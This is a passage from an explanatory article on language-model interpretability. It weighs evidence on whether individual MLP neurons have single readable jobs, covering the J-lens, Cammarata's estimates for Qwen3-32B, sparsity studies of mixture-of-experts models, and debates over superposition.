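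The lens may also miss much of what a vector contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took vectors that represent concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approximated each one as a sum of 16 directions from the J-lens. This sum, the J-lens part of the vector, typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but it had a large effect on what the model named. In one test, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-lens part of that item's vector for another item's moved the new item into the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. Other computations use information outside the J-lens part, such as the running character count that helps a model decide when to start a new line.

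Because the J-lens averages over contexts, it can give the same reading for a neuron that promotes a small group of words in every context and one that promotes different words in different contexts. This is especially relevant to neurons with no leading word. Suppose later layers turn a neuron's vector into a contribution of 1.6 to "coffee" in half of all contexts and 1.6 to "wine" in the other half. The J-lens gives each word 0.8, just as it would for a neuron that always contributes 0.8 to both. Running the model on particular texts, with and without the neuron, would distinguish the two cases.

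The lens is also linear, so its reading of $-w$ is always the exact reverse of its reading of $w$. A neuron's direct contribution before normalization reverses in the same way, but its effect through later layers may not, because a later neuron that reacts to $w$ may not react to $-w$ at all.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different source of error. Some positions have very noisy slopes, which distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines these with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens was better at finding the hidden words a model uses in its reasoning. But it is still a single matrix per layer, so it can't separate the coffee-or-wine neuron from the neuron that always promotes both.

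Most of the evidence for the J-lens comes from Claude models, which are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know how well their results carry over to small models. Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, including several from the Llama family.

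### Two unrelated concepts at once

Researchers turned away from neurons partly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap asked how often a neuron also contributes unrelated concepts, and found that it adds two at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This makes mixed triggers less of a problem than they seem. When a text about passwords activates the "John" neuron, the neuron doesn't also promote words about the Gospels, so other neurons don't have to cancel such an effect, as they would with neuron C from the first section.

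But the 1% covers only one kind of mixing:

| Neuron | What it adds | Two unrelated concepts at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron B | coffee, tea, juice and milk | No, the words are related |
| Neuron C | coffee, tea, help and paper | Yes |
| The "John" neuron | "John", in texts on unrelated subjects | No, the word is always the same |
| A gated neuron with drinks at the top of its list and tools at the bottom | Drinks when its activation is positive, tools when it is negative | No, it never adds both together |
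| A neuron whose words fit no pattern | Nothing recognizable | The words don't settle it |

The figure is a poor measure of how many related words a neuron promotes, because the share would be zero whether every neuron in a model promoted a single word or sixty related ones. The share also depends on what counts as related, which is debatable for a neuron like the one in GPT-2 that promotes both drinks and "sushi".

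The other 99% of cases do not necessarily each involve one clear concept. Some neurons adjust the model's confidence or follow token frequency, and their word lists may show no concept. A second concept could also go unnoticed if it has no single-token name.

A neuron can promote different words in different contexts without ever adding two unrelated concepts at once. The gated neuron in the table does this by changing sign, serving two features in the same way as the toy unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$. A low rate of simultaneous mixing is therefore compatible with neurons that share features, and even with superposition. In other cases, the rest of the model determines which word is predicted, as with the " though" and " however" neuron in GPT-2 Large and the coffee-or-wine example.

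The result seems to conflict with ROTATE, which splits every neuron's weight vector into 50 channels. If each channel of an output vector were a separate concept, nearly every neuron would add dozens of concepts at once. The conflict disappears if many channels are narrow parts of the same concept, or if their words are too far down the neuron's full list for someone reading only the top words to see them.

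### The same meaning in different layers

A second reason for giving up on neurons was that models seem to represent a concept differently from one layer to the next. If so, the same vector could have different meanings when neurons in different layers write it. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

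This is plausible because a vector that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there for later layers to read unless something removes it. This means researchers can compare neurons from different layers, for example to collect all the neurons that promote drinks.

The J-lens, which corrects for changes between layers, can still be necessary when a vector means the same thing throughout the middle of a model, because the vector may need translating for the last few layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues observed that these layers switch from the concepts the model is working with to the exact token it is about to produce. If most of the change happens there, the logit lens will misread many middle-layer vectors.

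### Many neurons for one fact

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that a person could follow. This counts against the remaining objection, that facts are spread over too many neurons for anyone to read. It also fits the earlier evidence that models recall facts by adding up partial contributions, and extends it from whole layers to single neurons.

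This finding would mean more if the neurons that affect the answer were related to the fact clearly more often than equally active neurons that don't affect it. On a question about the Colosseum, many active neurons probably promote words about Rome or Italy, including some that make no difference to the answer. The finding also doesn't explain how the model gets from a name to the right set of neurons, which the Google DeepMind team tried and mostly failed to explain for athletes.

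### Descriptions based on what a neuron promotes

If the "John" neuron is easier to understand from its contribution than from its triggers, automated descriptions should include the contribution. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, using two new ways to describe features, including single neurons. One used the logit lens to list the tokens that a feature promotes. The other amplified the feature while the model ran and recorded which tokens became more likely. A language model then turned the tokens into a short description.

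The researchers tested how well each description predicted what activates the feature and what text the model produces when the feature is amplified. Output-based descriptions predicted the effect on the model's text better than the usual trigger-based ones. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find texts that activate features previously thought to be "dead" because no known text activated them.

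We need to know both a neuron's triggers and its contribution to tell it apart from other neurons. Two neurons may both promote "John", one in texts about software and the other in texts about religion. Neurons that are active on the same texts may also have opposite effects, such as promoting or suppressing years.

In Part 2 of their post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both criteria and used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons mostly outperformed keyword and similarity searches at detection but did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as methods that require training.

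## Qwen: do most neurons have one main job?

Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron with unrelated triggers can still make a single clear contribution. A month earlier, in October 2026, Cammarata had gone further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most of the triggers only look unrelated. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier helped find the examples that convinced many researchers that neurons are tangled. The essay covers image and language models. Its best-known figure is a preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are considered separately.

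Cammarata thinks why features share a neuron matters more than how many do. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons combines features because they don't interfere with each other. Researchers who know one of a neuron's features can then infer almost nothing about the others, and they have to separate the network's features with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. If a neuron combines features because they are related, researchers can study the neuron itself.

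### The car and the dogs

Much of the early evidence for tangled neurons came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit, a set of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was saving space by storing the car feature across the dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it. *Zoom In* (2020) introduced superposition with this example.

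Recovering the car would take a later neuron that detects the combination of dog neurons the car activates. For example, if a car activates three dog neurons by 1 each and a dog activates only one of them, a neuron that adds the three activations, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU would output 1 for the car and 0 for the dog. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination, so the network wasn't storing the car, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes the best-known example of superposition in an image model, although other networks could still use superposition.

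Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak interpretability tools, which made the problem look worse. Architectural changes that help deep layers learn make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

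This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons isn't the cause. If features had to share neurons because there were too few, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, changing the architecture at the same size shouldn't have helped so much, and the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. But the result may not apply to language models, which probably need many more features than a network that sorts images into a fixed set of categories.

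### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Most of the remaining mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and, during training, adds new jobs that grow out of earlier ones. One neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The first step follows spelling and the second follows meaning. Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would see no connection and might call the neuron polysemantic. *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), which Cammarata co-wrote, already contained the idea, but Cammarata had not yet watched neurons grow. When Cammarata later retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they too were expanding to respond to things related to what they already responded to.

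If this explanation is right, a neuron should start with one job and later gain others that resemble the first more than they resemble other neurons' jobs. The accidental sharing in small networks should instead combine unrelated features. Researchers can test these predictions with copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Growth could also explain how a neuron comes to promote a semantic field. A neuron that promotes "coffee" already promotes "tea" a little through spillover. Where "tea" is also a plausible next word, this spillover reduces the loss, so training would tend to strengthen it.

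However, a neuron that grows in small steps can still end up with unrelated jobs. A hypothetical neuron might grow from "coffee" to "cup", from "cup" to "trophy" and from "trophy" to "football". If it later stopped responding to "cup" and "trophy", it would be a neuron for coffee and football. Its history would explain the combination, but we would still need to describe both jobs. The case for reading neurons directly therefore also depends on the offshoots staying small or close to the main job, which Cammarata says they usually do.

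### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron's positive activations are one pole, and its negative activations are the other.

| Estimated share of poles in Qwen3-32B | Jobs |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Counting poles separately makes sense for gated neurons because their positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the output. But it makes single jobs look more common than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that promotes drinks when its activation is positive and tools when it is negative counts as two poles with one main job each, even though the neuron has two jobs. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons.

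The estimate can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, a project that Cammarata started. That figure is the share of neurons whose activations a short description could predict fairly well. A neuron can have one main job and still fail that test, because the description is poor or doesn't fit the neuron's weaker activations.

Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a rough guide and says early reviewers felt lost without a number. The figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when considering only strong activations. Dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, gave roughly the same results as mixture-of-experts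 models, and so did much larger models such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata argues that a neuron's weaker activations are mostly for things related to what activates it strongly, so including them makes the neuron's range broader but not arbitrary. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the time. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

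How broad a neuron looks depends on which of its activations we examine. Suppose that in a sample of a million tokens, 10 are about the Titanic. If we examine the top 3% of the neuron's activations, we get 30,000 tokens, at most 10 of them about the Titanic, and the neuron would seem to respond to ships, steam and much else. If we instead examine every activation at least half as high as the highest one, we may get only those 10 tokens, and the neuron would seem to respond just to the Titanic.

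Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and would rather trust the range and sparsity each neuron has learned. This avoids treating a rare topic like a common one, but it also relies more on the judgment of the person counting, which makes the 90% figure harder for others to check.

Some apparent extra jobs come from the tools. When the Titanic neuron seemed to have an unrelated job, it was often because "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. The same problem affects the "John" neuron, whose triggers have little in common apart from their connection to what it promotes.

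### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published a more systematic study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few blocks of neurons, called experts, to process each token. A "shared expert" processes every token.

For each token, the team kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and switched off the other 92.2%, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They switched off nothing in the shared expert.

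If the original loss were 2.00, a rise of 2.9% would lower a typical probability for the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. This change is small, but it is an average, and the effect on some tokens could be much larger. If the whole increase fell on one token in 100, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of about 330.

The researchers worked separately on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both factors of a gated neuron are negative. As with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, these activations can make sense but are usually small, so a size cutoff tends to remove them.

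Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They could also describe these activations most precisely. They concluded that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, but acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Grouping activations by their role

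The texts that activate a neuron may look unrelated even when the neuron does the same thing in all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore sorted activations by their role in the model:

1. For a given activation, trace which earlier neurons caused it and how later neurons use the output. Together, these connections form a subcircuit.
2. Identify what the neuron does in that subcircuit.
3. Group similar subcircuits into "modes".

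Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. The others had a few modes.

This approach replaces the question of whether "coffee" and "sushi" belong to one concept with a question about the model's own computation. But someone still has to decide when two subcircuits are similar enough to count as one. If the "John" neuron were in this model, different earlier neurons would recognize the password program and the Gospel, but the neuron's effect on the output would be the same. A method might therefore find two modes if it emphasized causes, but would find one if it emphasized effects.

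The study includes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The two words share the ending "ado", so the second mode may have grown from the first through spelling, as "diy" did from "iy". Tornadoes also occur in Colorado, so the connection could be geographical. The label "Colorado" would describe the neuron's usual behavior well, but not its behavior on a text about a tornado in Oklahoma. Whether the neuron has one main job depends on whether we want to describe its average behavior or predict what it does on every text.

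A neuron's small number of modes is more meaningful if other directions have more modes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

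Tigges and colleagues included a baseline of random directions, each of which combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If the procedure divided these directions into equally few and equally clear modes, the result would reflect the procedure more than the neurons. If neurons did better than random directions, that would show they are better units than arbitrary combinations, but not that they are better than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arora and colleagues made that harder comparison for subject-verb agreement and found that neurons did about as well as the features.

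### What the descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in several ways, three of which produced these headline results:

| Task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: judge whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulation: predict the activation on each token | Recovers 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off | The most damage that could be restored |
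| Synthesis: write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any observed | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Detection is fairly easy on random text because, as in the earlier example of "2000" and "2001", such text seldom contains the cases that would show that a description is too broad.

An accuracy of 95% can also lead to many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on passages that don't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would predict activity in about 51, but on average only about one of these would activate the neuron.

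To simulate a neuron, the researchers switch it off and replace its activations with the predicted ones. In an invented example, switching the neuron off raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and even an ideal simulation would bring it back only to 2.02, so the restorable damage is 0.08. Recovering 73% of that lowers the loss to about 2.04, which is 58% of the way back to the original. The 73% also applies only where activations are strong, so it doesn't show that the descriptions capture the weak activations that widen a neuron's field.

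A more important limit for neurons that promote many words is that a description can score well by predicting when the neuron is active, without identifying which words it promotes. During simulation, the model multiplies the predicted activation by the neuron's real output vector. If that vector promotes sixty drinks, the simulated neuron promotes the same sixty drinks, even if the description doesn't mention drinks. Detection and synthesis also test only the activation.

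The synthesis result is impressive because the agents can't succeed by remembering an existing passage. It shows that they understood something about what drives the neuron to its highest values. But if a neuron responds most strongly to coffee and less strongly to other drinks, a text full of coffee references would succeed without covering the other drinks.

### A smaller share but a larger number

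Because the 92.2% figure came from a single model, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number the model needed still rose about 20-fold.

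| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

How hard it is for a person to follow a computation depends on the number of neurons involved, not the share. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for one token, even if each has a perfect label. But that number covers nearly everything that affects the next-token probabilities. A narrower question, such as the choice between "has" and "have", may involve only a few hundred neurons.

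Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. The limit allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2.0. This makes the test somewhat stricter for larger models, though we can't tell from the totals how much this contributes to the 20-fold increase.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Including the shared expert, all of whose neurons the original test kept, the share that remains is about 18%. That implies roughly 500 neurons per layer in the shared expert, so the test kept about 820 of 4,600 active neurons instead of 320 of 4,096. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the limit. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% suggests.

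Another objection is that the router could make neurons in the experts look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the team measured them on the tokens the router had sent them. For example, a neuron that responds to any capitalized word would look like a neuron for place names if it received only text about geography.

To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, which clusters similar items, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The team has not yet run this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The result may differ there because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

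This measure of selectivity can also underrate neurons that cover a semantic field. A neuron that responds to "coffee", "tea", "juice" and forty other drinks is active on many distinct tokens, so it looks less selective than a neuron for one word, even though both may have a single job.

None of this directly tests the 90% estimate. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, each with one job, or a few hundred with several jobs each. The team plans to test the estimate in a separate study by labeling neurons.

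### Which texts did the researchers test?

A neuron may have one main job on ordinary text and another on unusual text. In testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the concern is that researchers want interpretability for exactly the situations in which a model does something new or harmful. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and suggests several kinds of text for further tests:

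- Prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a series of observations from a randomly generated environment.
- Random words and phrases.
- Glitch tokens and other sequences that cause strange behavior.
- System prompts and documents about how the model should behave, which may have received special emphasis in training.
- Attempts to make the model ignore its safety training.

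The post also proposes that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. On a recipe for coffee, the explanation "this neuron promotes drinks" adds little, because anyone can see that words for drinks are likely. It would be more useful on a text where such words seem unlikely but the neuron is active.

A corpus of 10 billion tokens probably contains many kinds of unusual text, but they may be too rare to affect an average. If a neuron behaves differently on one text in a million, its description can be wrong about every such text and still score close to 100% in a test on ordinary text. The agents can write new texts, which could help if they look for activations that contradict the description as well as ones that confirm it.

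### Replies to the claim that networks are clean

Several researchers objected more to the essay's conclusion than to its individual observations. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a major change for the field. Nanda also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

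Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be roughly right because they concern different things. A label for every neuron would be like a list of an engine's parts, which doesn't explain how they work together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Even if every neuron had one job, the superposition hypothesis could still hold in the residual stream. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, superposition means that a network represents more features as directions than its activations have dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons but only 768 residual stream dimensions, so at most 768 of the neurons' output vectors could all be at right angles to one another.

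Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this middle position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its neurons, as long as the model is well trained and close to its full capacity. (A model with capacity to spare wouldn't need compression anywhere.) There are four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, as features interfere with each other.
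- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors from interference would probably cost more than it gained.
- A Goodfire method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The last reason depends on VPD's accuracy. VPD could miss rare subcomponents or treat several related ones as one, and either error would make the count too low. The first two reasons fit well with weak promotion of unrelated words. If output vectors share a crowded residual stream, even a neuron with one job will have small nonzero dot products with unrelated words.

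One objection, which Linsefors also addresses, is that a language model seems to store more facts than it has neurons. Neurons that promote broad groups of words could explain how. In the Rome example, the model picked out one word by combining a neuron for Italian things with one for capitals. With 100 neurons for places and 10 for kinds of things, a model could in principle pick out up to 1,000 answers. It would need other neurons to recognize the right place and kind in the text, but not a neuron for each answer or neurons that mix unrelated facts.

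### A strong activation with a shallow output

Goodfire's test ranks neurons by activation, but the number of words a neuron affects depends on its output vector, so removing weak activations doesn't reveal how many words the remaining neurons promote. The table compares neurons A and B from the first section with an invented neuron D, assuming a cutoff activation of 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Dot products | Contribution to "coffee" | Survives the cutoff? |
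|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weakly active | 0.2 | 1.5 with "coffee" | 0.3 | No |
| B | 2 | 0.4 with each of four drinks | 0.8 | Yes |
| D | 0.8 | 3 with "coffee" | 2.4 | No |

The cutoff keeps neuron B, which is strongly active but promotes four words equally and only slightly. It removes neuron D, although D contributes three times as much to "coffee" as B does. If most of the strong neurons in a model resembled B, keeping them could still preserve its predictions, because their small boosts would add up on the words their groups share. So the small rise in loss is compatible with either mostly narrow or mostly broad neurons.

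Counting jobs doesn't distinguish these cases either. By Cammarata's standard, a neuron for drinks has one main job, just as a neuron for "coffee" does. A neuron like C, which promotes "coffee", "tea", "help" and "paper", would count against the estimate, but it would pass the cutoff as easily as neuron B.

Weak activations and shallow outputs can also occur together. Suppose the Titanic neuron has an activation of 4 on a text about the Titanic and 0.4 on one about steam engines, and its dot product with "ship" is 0.5. It adds 2 to the logit for "ship" in the first text and 0.2 in the second, which multiplies the odds of "ship" by about 7.4 and 1.2. Ignoring the second text makes the neuron seem to respond to a narrower range of texts, but doesn't change how many words it promotes alongside "ship" in the first.

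To measure the breadth of the output, we could take only the strongly active neurons and calculate what share $q_t$ of each neuron's total positive contribution goes to each word, after subtracting the average contribution across the vocabulary. The effective number of promoted words is then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_t q_t^2}$$

Neuron A has an $N$ of 1 and neurons B and C have an $N$ of 4, ignoring the small correction for the average in a large vocabulary. Small contributions from noise can inflate $N$, so we would need to compare the neurons with random vectors of the same length. People or a language model would still have to judge whether the words are related. For neurons in earlier layers, we would also have to include the effects of later layers. Calculating $N$ for the 320 neurons that Goodfire kept in each layer could show whether strong activations usually come with narrow outputs.
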